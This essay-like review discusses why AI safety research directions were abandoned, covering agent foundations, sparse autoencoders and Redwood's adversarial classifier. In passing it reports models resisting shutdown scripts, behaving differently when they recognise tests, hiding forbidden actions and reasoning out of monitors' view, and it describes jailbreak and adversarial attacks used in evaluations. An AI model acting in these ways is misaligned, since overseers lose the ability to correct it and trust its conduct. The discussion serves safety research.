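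### The argument over what agent foundations achieved

People still disagree about whether MIRI was right to abandon its research direction. The argument intensified in 2026 around a series of posts by Richard Ngo, who had worked on safety at DeepMind and OpenAI. He thinks alignment researchers were wrong to give up deep theory for practical work on existing systems, and that this work helped speed up the AI race.

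Critics of agent foundations replied that it had produced very little. One doubted that intelligence is simple enough to have a theory like those of physics, and argued that if it isn't, every theorem must rest on unrealistic assumptions. A former MIRI research associate, whose idea became one of the agenda's better-known results, now thinks it has little connection to the AI systems that companies are building. He still loves the work, which he calls an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but dislikes overselling it.

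By contrast, a MIRI employee commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser called the team "a slam dunk at the time", because its ideas now shape how people discuss agency. Both descriptions could be true, since ideas can become standard vocabulary among people who think about AI without helping anyone align a system.

Defenders also say that hardly anyone tried. One reader of MIRI's January 2024 update guessed that 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. She compared them to physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, and pointed out that Newton, Darwin and Einstein all made sudden advances that few others expected.

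If her guess is roughly right, the failure so far is only weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. But that doesn't show that the next 20 people would do better. People remember the theorists whose strange ideas worked, and nobody keeps a list of those whose ideas failed. As in the earlier example with a 1% monthly chance, supporters of the agenda have to argue from the value of success. Ngo and his allies do this, arguing that a true theory of agency would be worth a great deal.

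Their most distinctive argument is that MIRI's theory did little harm when it failed, leaving behind some papers and disappointed mathematicians. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) contrasts this with the career of Paul Christiano, who wrote several agent foundations papers before he became the leading advocate of practical alignment work. Christiano expected AI to become very powerful through existing methods, without new insights into intelligence, and Ngo agrees that this has proved correct. At OpenAI, Christiano helped develop a technique in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. The technique helped make ChatGPT a success, which brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

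Christiano has defended this work. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if its makers had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also argued that if researchers held back such techniques, people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would then be more abrupt. Ngo rejects both claims. He cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on ratings to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. He thinks the second claim is too convenient, since researchers can use it to justify speeding up almost anything.

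Ngo makes the stronger argument in the exchange about ratings, but his larger case depends on what would have happened otherwise. A respondent pointed out that improving AI was always easier than aligning it, and that anyone who convinced people of AI's importance would inevitably inspire some of them to build it. This applies to MIRI too. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm became an early backer. That introduction may have sped up AI more than publishing any of the papers MIRI withheld would have.

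Theory may also do harm if it succeeds. MIRI kept its results private after 2017 because it feared they might help other developers, and as Ngo understands it, MIRI once hoped to build advanced AI itself. Several people raised this concern with Ngo, and one argued that a deep scientific insight should help AI builders more than a piece of engineering, because it applies more widely. Ngo replied that he believes theory favours alignment, but accepted that he still had to explain why.

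Even if he can, harmlessness is a low standard. It is a reason to choose agent foundations over work that speeds up dangerous AI, but not over monitoring, policy or other fairly safe work.

Ngo raises one possibility that could mean MIRI left theory too early. He thinks both MIRI and Christiano saw theory mainly as a way to build an aligned AI from scratch, which nobody now has time to do. He hopes instead to use it to align the neural networks that companies are already building. If that is possible, theory needs to become useful much sooner, but it doesn't need to be nearly as useful. He hasn't shown that it is possible, but any theory group that wants support now should be asked whether its work could help in this way.

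People in the argument also disagree about what counts as theory. One of Ngo's critics defended recent technical work by listing the parts that seemed most real to her, including mathematical studies of how networks learn and attempts to define an agent in terms of cause and effect. Ngo answered that these were much closer to the research he recommended than to the practical work he criticised.

### Theory programmes that narrowed or continued

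The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, found a faster way to reject bad theories. Its first major problem was how to get an AI system to report the information it holds internally. Suppose a system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show, and a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The system may detect the theft internally, but if people train it by checking its answers against the camera image, they will reward it for reporting that the diamond is safe.

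The centre's researchers would propose a training method and then try to describe a possible system on which it would fail. They could reject a proposal within days, long before anyone had built a career on it. The test was very strict because a hypothetical failure was enough, and it may have ruled out methods that would work on most real systems. But it gave the group a reason to move on that didn't depend on how anyone felt about the research.

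No proposal proved to be a full solution, so the centre narrowed its work to a mathematical part of the problem. It now tries to predict a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal numbers instead of running it many times. Researchers can check whether the analysis predicts a network's average output as accurately as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. MIRI never had such a clear target for its 2017 programme. The danger, as with Carnap, is that solving the smaller problem may stop helping with the larger one. The work continued after the centre's founder, Christiano, left in 2024 to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

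Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism continued with much the same aims at a different organisation. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner needs one of its hypotheses to be true, but a system smaller than the world can't hold a complete hypothesis about it. Kosoy's framework lets the reasoner describe only part of the world and prepare for the worst case in the rest. MIRI named it among its most interesting public work in 2020, in the same document in which it gave up on the undisclosed directions. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported continuing research on it, including work by trainees at MATS, and was spinning the project off. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists a related topic, how training shapes a system's behaviour in new situations, as a research area for the British government's Alignment Project.

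These programmes survived partly because none of them depended on a single employer continuing to believe in them. They haven't yet delivered what their founders hoped for, so their survival is better evidence of how they were organised than of how good their ideas are.

### Whether AI can revive a theory agenda

MIRI and its leaders left theory because it was too slow. AI may make theory much faster, and if it does, they ought to reconsider that decision. By early 2026, AI was working on research-level mathematics, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a challenge that gave AI models a week to solve ten research questions. In 2024, the person helping MIRI's theorists find a new home already wanted to keep their field alive so that it would be ready if AI could speed it up.

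As of December 2026, no alignment group seems to have publicly reopened an abandoned theory agenda for this reason. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), somebody asked whether anyone was trying. A theorist answered that he and his colleague used AI models every day, mostly to find known results. He said the models could sometimes complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, but had been almost useless for anything new, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense. The pair were still testing the latest models, which were better at the tasks earlier ones could already do.

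That is two people's experience with models that are improving quickly, and it could be out of date within months. But agent foundations might benefit later than the rest of mathematics, because an AI system that proves theorems needs somebody to state them, and MIRI's theorists spent most of their time looking for the right definitions. Soares wrote in 2018 that naming the problem precisely was half the battle. If the definitions take nine tenths of the time, a tool that makes proofs instant will speed up the programme by only about 11%.

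Anyone who wanted to restart this work would also need to know where to begin. A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion, recalled that MIRI had once tried to divide alignment into problems that would appeal to mathematicians, but he no longer knew which were still open. An up-to-date list of those problems, with notes on why earlier attempts failed, would take fairly little work to produce while the people who worked on them are still around to ask.

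Quanta Magazine reports that some mathematicians are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and new companies that build AI for mathematics. Theorists who would once have had to learn experimental machine learning from scratch can now be hired for their mathematical skill. This weakens skill lock-in, but many of those jobs involve making AI more capable, so theorists who leave may not move to another alignment direction.

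## Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

MIRI's theorists had no experiment they could use to decide whether to stop, but interpretability researchers can test their methods on real models. Google DeepMind's team did so with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and in March 2025 it cut its investment in them. Anthropic, whose research had started the enthusiasm for SAEs, changed its priorities later and for somewhat different reasons.

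### How an SAE works

A language model represents each word or part of a word in a text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers would like to interpret these numbers one at a time, but many of the neurons that produce them seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns.

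An SAE is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It has its own set of features, usually many more than the number of activations, and each feature stands for one fixed pattern. Given a list of activations x, the SAE computes how strongly each feature is active and rebuilds the list by adding up the active patterns. In the standard version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

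x̂ is the rebuilt list, f₁ to f_M are the non-negative strengths of the M features, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to use few features at a time.

Suppose the activations (3, 4) often appear together. The SAE could rebuild them with two features, one for each number, at strengths 3 and 4. Or it could learn a single feature with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and use it at strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the first adds 7λ to the loss and the second only 5λ, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that such recurring patterns are the model's own concepts, and they work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most. But the loss doesn't require a feature to make sense to a person or to match anything the model uses.

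In October 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* described an SAE trained on a very small language model. Its features, which included ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences, were much easier to interpret than the model's neurons. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

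SAEs also need no labelled examples, so they might reveal things that nobody had thought to look for. Marks came to realise that many people saw them as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on a complete and highly accurate account of what a model computes. With such an account, people could check a model for dangerous features before releasing it. Meanwhile, researchers could easily show progress by designing an SAE that made smaller errors with the same number of active features, and publishing the improvement.

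### Warnings in 2024

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that those errors were still large. Replacing a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole computation would require replacing activations at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

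He thought few people outside interpretability had noticed, partly because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. A rise in a model's prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last small improvements take the most computing power. Leo Gao, who had trained SAEs at OpenAI, broadly agreed. Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's team, thought the claim was probably true but hard to quantify. He said nobody knew how to judge an SAE's quality, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

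That was a reasonable guess, since an inaccurate tool can still be useful. Nobody knew how much error an SAE could make before it became useless for safety, so the warning was worrying but didn't justify stopping the work.

Other people had doubted the whole field for longer. Dan Hendrycks says he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety because he was sceptical of it, and he later called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". But a critic who rejected the direction from the start offers no guidance on when those who joined it should leave.

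### The harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs already made anything new possible, so they looked for a task that other people cared about and that anyone could score without reference to interpretability. They chose to use a model's activations to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request is disguised.

The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. This probe is "dense" because it uses every activation. The alternative was a sparse probe that used only a few SAE features. The team expected the dense probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, such as punctuation. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should do this less, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

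The team used Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model that Google had released publicly. They took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. These prompts made up the 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and types of misleading harmless prompts that were not in the training data.

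| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | Perfect | Almost perfect |
| Probe on one SAE feature | Failed to fit the training examples | Worse than the dense probe |
| Probe on about 20 SAE features | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations | Almost perfect | Slightly but clearly worse |

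The dense probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A score of 1 would mean it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Sparse probes with five or more features closed most of the gap, but they lost more accuracy than the dense probe when the prompts changed, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team suspected the test was unfair because the original SAEs had been trained on ordinary text and might lack features for conversations. So they trained the SAEs further on chats. They also tried training new SAEs from scratch, resetting some features, and adding the test's own prompts to the training data. All the versions trained on chats performed about equally well, closing about half the gap to the dense probe, and the best single feature sometimes came close to the dense probe's performance. But even a dense probe did worse on activations reconstructed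 by the SAEs than on the model's own activations, by about 0.05 with the original SAE and 0.04 with the improved one, so the SAEs were losing relevant information.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its training data. Early on, the team noticed that one of the SAE features that best distinguished the two training datasets responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed this and similar flaws before the final comparison. That probably helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned them. In a separate study, however, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by checking which texts gave a linear probe its highest scores.

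### Why the team needed more than one result

Smith and colleagues called the results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They saw several possible explanations. Harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Their SAEs might have learned the right concepts poorly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Or an SAE might represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true at once.

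Results from other groups tipped the decision:

- Farrell and colleagues had disappointing results when they used SAEs to make a model forget selected information.
- A group led by Zhengxuan Wu found that SAEs did poorly at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations.
- Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 datasets. SAE probes seldom won, except when many of the labels were wrong and perhaps when there were few examples.
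- Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

SAEs also had successes, but many seemed narrow. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, used SAEs to control whether a model wrote regular expressions (search patterns in computer code), a concept that should be easy for an SAE to isolate. Researchers at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology. This advantage came from taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that a more flexible ordinary probe could often do as well.

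SAEs also had flaws that showed up without any comparison. Sometimes a general feature failed to activate because a more specific one activated in its place. Other features were active on a large share of all words and seemed to mean nothing. Google DeepMind's SAEs were prone to this second problem because their training penalised the average number of active features. If an SAE has 1,000 features and ten are active on an average word, the penalty is the same whether each feature is active on 1% of words, or five are active on every word and the other 995 on about 0.5% each.

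The team changed the penalty and removed most of these features with only a small increase in error. A reader objected that the removed features might have been real parts of the model's computation, and that splitting them up could make an SAE look more interpretable while making it less accurate. The team agreed that this was plausible, so it couldn't tell whether it had improved the SAE.

Several weak results can add up to strong evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that SAEs are a major advance, and that a major advance would fail half of such tests, because some tasks don't suit it, while a minor tool would fail nine in ten. One failure lowers the chance to 36%, and four independent failures lower it to 9%. But if all four failures came from the same mistake in test design, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

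The team concluded that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses for them wouldn't be so hard to find. It deprioritised research on improving SAEs, but said it might return to that work if somebody made progress on their main flaws. Its new topics included comparing versions of the same model, studying models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer.

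Later evidence has mostly supported the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features to count how many an SAE found. The SAE accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. On activations from real models, they compared trained SAEs with versions that had some part, such as the features' patterns, fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.69 for sparse probing, against 0.72. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the comparison suggests that the field's usual scores are weak evidence of whether an SAE has found a model's concepts.

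### What the probing test can show

Marks, who works at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might have failed the harmful-intent test, because the test measured whether a classifier performs better on unfamiliar examples when it relies on only a few sensible concepts. The same objection applies to most of the other probing results, so they shouldn't count as independent failures, but it doesn't apply to the poor results in steering and forgetting.

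Marks also described a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Because gender and profession were linked in the training data, the classifier had partly learned to detect gender. They found and switched off the features related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. An ordinary probe can't do this, because it needs such examples to learn what to ignore.

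But somebody found that Marks's favourite example had the same problem as the others, since simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still thought the method could solve problems that almost no other technique could. Another participant doubited that such problems would come up much in practice, because anyone willing to put serious effort into interpretability could use that effort to collect better examples instead.

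A reader raised a different objection, that the test started from people's concept of harmful intent, while SAEs are interesting because they might find the concepts the model uses, which could be slightly different. He compared this to a general who recruits foreign troops and can better predict what they will do if he understands their notion of honour, even if it doesn't match his own. He suggested predicting the model's behaviour as a better test, such as whether it is about to refuse a request.

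Nanda replied that he would have been content if SAE probes had come close to the dense probe, but that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. His team disagreed about how much weight this one test deserved.

Nanda is right that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so it matters if a probe that takes little compute can do it and an SAE can't. That is nearly enough for a team to decide what to work on next. But Marks's objection matters to anyone who wants to know why SAEs failed, because it leaves open whether a better SAE would help.

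### When the evidence arrived

Most of the negative results came out within about six months, and the team acted on them almost immediately.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| 2024 | Bushnaq warns about the size of SAEs' errors |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | SAEs do poorly in tests of forgetting, steering and probing |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's team deprioritises SAEs |
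| December 2025 | The same team explains why it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal |
| December 2026 | Anthropic's team announces that it has moved towards present-day safety work |

The longer delay came before the tests. Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made "significant tactical errors". It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of features. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether SAEs could make activations understandable in general, even though that was its reason for studying them.

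This isn't quite a delayed exit, because the team couldn't have acted on evidence that nobody had yet. But it could probably have gathered some of that evidence sooner, since linear probes were well known long before SAEs and the team released a large set of SAEs for Gemma 2 in mid-2024. A failure before then would have been easier to dismiss, because SAEs were new and improving quickly. So the avoidable delay was probably some months, not the whole period since October 2023.

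### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

The team concluded from this experience that researchers should choose a "North Star", a meaningful goal on the way to safe AI, and then a proxy task that they can try on today's models. A good proxy task is one where success would make them believe they had made progress on the goal.

Its main example came from Anthropic, where the rate of bad behaviour on existing safety tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Jack Lindsey's team there found a pattern in the activations linked to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The North Star in this example was to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, and the proxy task was to do this with Sonnet 4.5. The best method used a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting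 prompts. SAEs did no better, although people had hoped they would find cleaner patterns for this kind of use.

Exploratory projects can start without a proxy task. Google DeepMind recommends giving researchers a fixed period to follow their curiosity, and its own team aims for two weeks. At the end, they should look for a task that demonstrates the value of what they have found, and move on if they can't find one. They can extend the work once, for another fixed period, and ideally they discuss the extension with somebody outside the project. Projects with slower experiments, such as designing new kinds of network, get more time.

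A time box is looser than the kill criterion discussed earlier because it fixes a date in advance but no condition. The team lets researchers choose the proxy task after they have their results. That makes sense for exploration, since nobody knows beforehand what they will find, but a determined researcher can usually find some task on which the work looks useful. The conversation with an outsider may therefore do more to end bad projects than the proxy task.

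### The case against proxy tasks

These limits could end good research too early. If a sound idea has a 20% chance of showing a promising sign in any two-week period, a two-week limit with one two-week extension would end the work 64% of the time. The team's answer is that people can try another approach to the same problem. This helps if the first approach was one of many, but it helps less if the problem needs one difficult idea that takes months to develop.

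Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher who defended deep theory in the dispute about MIRI, made a broader objection in reply to Google DeepMind. He argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that researchers can rarely explain in advance how such discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin, he said, couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have done worse if they had considered only plans that would prove useful within ten years. He feared that a new generation of researchers would give up on fundamental progress without knowing what they had given up. He added that his harshest remarks were about other parts of AI safety, which he considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

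Others replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risk from AI a good deal without a deep theory of intelligence. The team accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagreed about how many. But they thought that too many already did, because it is the most enjoyable kind of work, and that people more often persist too long than give up too soon.

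They offered no figures for that last claim, and such figures would be hard to collect because premature exits leave little evidence. Their own experience with SAEs may have made them more worried about staying too long than they should be. Still, the advice was for the next researcher deciding what to do, in a field where they thought most people weren't yet working this way, and it would be much riskier if everybody followed it.

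The other worry is that researchers will get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss any model that deceives more carefully.

This has already happened to some extent with one of the field's best proxy tasks. Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and had other researchers try to discover it, which seems to be a direct test of understanding. The researchers also had the model's training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, and a good search through the data turned out to work well. A team could succeed that way without learning how to uncover a goal when no such documents exist.

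The Sonnet 4.5 result could be misleading in a similar way. If the pattern Anthropic subtracted also contained something related to bad behaviour, removing it might have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but says researchers have to check for it.

Proxy tasks also favour whatever works on current models. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, and gives an example where this worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they ended the investigation. Later, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

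In this case the simple method gave the right answer for one model, but it relied on the model's written reasoning, and models may not always write out what matters.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

By the end of 2026 that concern had become much more pressing. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Over the previous year it had shifted towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think.

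One reason was that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" during these incidents, and interpretability researchers were well placed to help. The team also wanted to understand how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations because, Lindsey wrote, alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

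These would be good reasons to change course even if the old agenda had been going well, so Anthropic's announcement is only weak evidence that complete understanding is impossible. It is better evidence that a long-term agenda had become hard to justify as the main priority when more capable models were already causing trouble. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, had changed course mainly because it was disappointed with its results, although it also thought that newer models offered better problems to study.

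The two teams also work differently. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking final results but not very helpful during the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. His team would pick an interesting behaviour and try many methods until it understood what was going on. Google DeepMind considered the team unusually successful at this, but thought most researchers would need stricter limits. So a group can move to practical problems without choosing a proxy task at the start.

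### What both teams still use SAEs for

Google DeepMind's team thinks SAEs are most useful for discovery, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person or thing. The team thinks researchers who already have a specific question do better to collect examples and train a probe.

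Anthropic uses SAEs in much the same way, and more enthusiastically. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson called them a valuable tool for studying safety problems in *Circuits Updates*. Researchers start from a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look for important features that were active in it. They can use those features to monitor other conversations or to trace what led to the behaviour.

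This is slow because an ordinary SAE produces a separate set of features for every word. If 50 features are active on each word of a 300-word answer, somebody has to go through 15,000 results, many of them about grammar. Der and colleagues tried averaging the activations over a whole answer before training the SAE, which would leave only 50 results. In one example, a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new one's were about wrong answers to number puzzles.

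An AI judge preferred the new features 77% of the time as a full description of an answer. But it picked the right answer from ten 74% of the time using the new features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones. The new SAEs summarise better but lose detail, which is probably a good tradeoff for someone checking thousands of conversations.

There is now also an alternative to SAEs for this task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the SAE's features with ordinary sentences. One language model describes a list of activations in words, another tries to rebuild the activations from the description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented its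 situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

The new method shares an old weakness, because its training doesn't directly reward explanations for being true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it from the start on a practical task, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents using the method did better than those using the alternatives. Kantamneni, whose earlier study had helped discourage work on SAEs, co-led the project. He moved on without having to leave interpretability, and his experience with failed comparisons presumably helped in the new work.

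### Whether the field left the wrong thing

In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, questioned the reason for using SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an old image model in which researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer. He attributes this to ordinary problems with the network's design and to weak tools for studying it. He reports that with later design improvements, and the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

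*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for language models. It reports that neurons matter on relatively few inputs, that people can describe them briefly, and that the descriptions predict when the neurons will be active. Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, and the work is too recent for others to have tested it thoroughly.

If he is right, SAEs were a solution to a problem that mostly didn't exist, and researchers could have studied the neurons directly. Deprioritising SAEs would then look even better than it did in 2025, but giving up on complete reverse-engineering would look worse, because the team had based that decision partly on how little SAEs and related methods had achieved. Marks had warned that a failure can be evidence against more or less than people assume, and here it would be evidence against less.

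Google DeepMind has already said that people should judge ambitious reverse-engineering, like any simpler method, by whether it helps with real tasks. Goodfire's researchers could therefore check such a claim by running the harmful-intent test on neurons, with the same prompts and the same dense probe to beat. Marks's objection would apply to that test too, so they would do better to add a task such as finding a hidden goal without access to the training data.

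## Small research groups and individuals who changed course

Redwood Research, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, gave up on interpretability about two years before Google DeepMind's team cut its investment in SAEs. Redwood dropped another research direction around the same time. Its leaders had written down beforehand how they thought they might fail, and they have since described both exits at length.

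In October 2021, when Redwood Research had ten staff, it answered questions from the public about its plans. Somebody asked what would have gone wrong if it had wasted hundreds of person-years by 2027. Redwood replied that it might have done the research badly. Its projects might also have failed despite good work, which would most clearly count as a failure by the group if the reason could have been known in advance. Or the projects might have succeeded but been useless because the group was confused about the alignment problem.

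### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood's first project tested adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. In a deliberately artificial task, one language model continued pieces of fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that injured a character. The team wanted a classifier that let through no injuries that anyone could find, because a single failure by a powerful AI system might be catastrophic.

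*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors attacked the classifier in rounds. They first wrote misleading passages by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The team retrained the classifier on the passages from each round.

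| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attackers needed twice as long, but they still succeeded. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through.

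Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, published a much less positive verdict in September 2022, under the name dmz, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had made far less progress on alignment than it hoped and regretted the tone of its first announcement. But it didn't think the failure was a proper negative result, because its own choices might explain it. Contractors had mostly written borderline passages, such as one that only implied somebody's throat had been slit the day before. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with its best tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks.

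Fixing all this would have meant starting again, and the team thought it could learn faster on simpler tasks that a computer could check. It spent several months on those, made less progress than it wanted, and stopped. An adviser on that work later said the team should have been able to decide within a month or two. He attributed part of the delay to the team's unfamiliarity with earlier research, which once left it stuck for weeks on what turned out to be a standard problem.

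In March 2023 outside critics, who also objected to Redwood's ties to its main funder, called the failure "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds of researchers had tried for almost a decade to make image classifiers robust. The best systems still got fewer than half of the images right on a leading benchmark that allowed only changes people could barely see, whereas Redwood had let its attackers change anything. The critics thought Redwood should have read more and consulted specialists before it began.

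The adviser replied that any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed. People had told him that several of his own most successful projects would predictably fail. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem and then taken too long to notice that its approaches weren't working.

The critics' charge is serious by Redwood's 2021 standard, because much of the reason for the failure was knowable in advance. But a project with a small chance of success can still be worth a few months, as in the earlier worked example, if the team quickly learns whether it will work. The adviser and the critics mostly agreed on this.

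There is also a case that Redwood left too early. Anthropic later trained what it called constitutional classifiers to stop people from tricking its models into giving dangerous answers. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in 2025 and released in January 2026, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, now Redwood's chief scientist, noted how similar this was to the injury project. Greenblatt thought Redwood could perhaps have done a version of it in 2022 or 2023. That version would have needed a realistic definition of failure and a model that answered questions, whereas the injury project had used stories.

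Redwood had aimed for a classifier that never failed, and when it couldn't build one, it dropped the method as well as the goal. A classifier that only makes attacks much harder turned out to be useful, but this was hard to see before ChatGPT, when few people were trying to trick chatbots. Redwood's earlier work doesn't seem to have given Anthropic a head start. Redwood's leader, Buck Shlegeris, asked the researcher Ethan Perez, who said it hadn't had much influence.

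### Redwood's interpretability programme

At the end of 2021, when Redwood's leaders still thought the classifier project had gone fairly well, they split the group between adversarial training and interpretability. Anthropic had shared some unpublished work that made interpretability look promising. Shlegeris also thought interpretability suited him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now thinks this was a poor reason, since that skill turned out not to matter much.

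Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the programme's main product, a test of whether an explanation of a network is correct. Researchers might think, for example, that one part of a network checks only whether a string of brackets, such as (()), has as many opening as closing ones. If they are right, the network should perform as well as before when that part's output is replaced with its output on any other string that passes the same check. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements at random wherever the explanation allows them, and measures how much worse the network performs.

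Redwood tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets balance. A score of 100% meant the network did as well as usual, and 0% meant it did as badly as if someone had shuffled the right answers. Redwood's explanation scored 88% when it spelled out how one part worked, 84% when it spelled out another, and 72% when it spelled out both.

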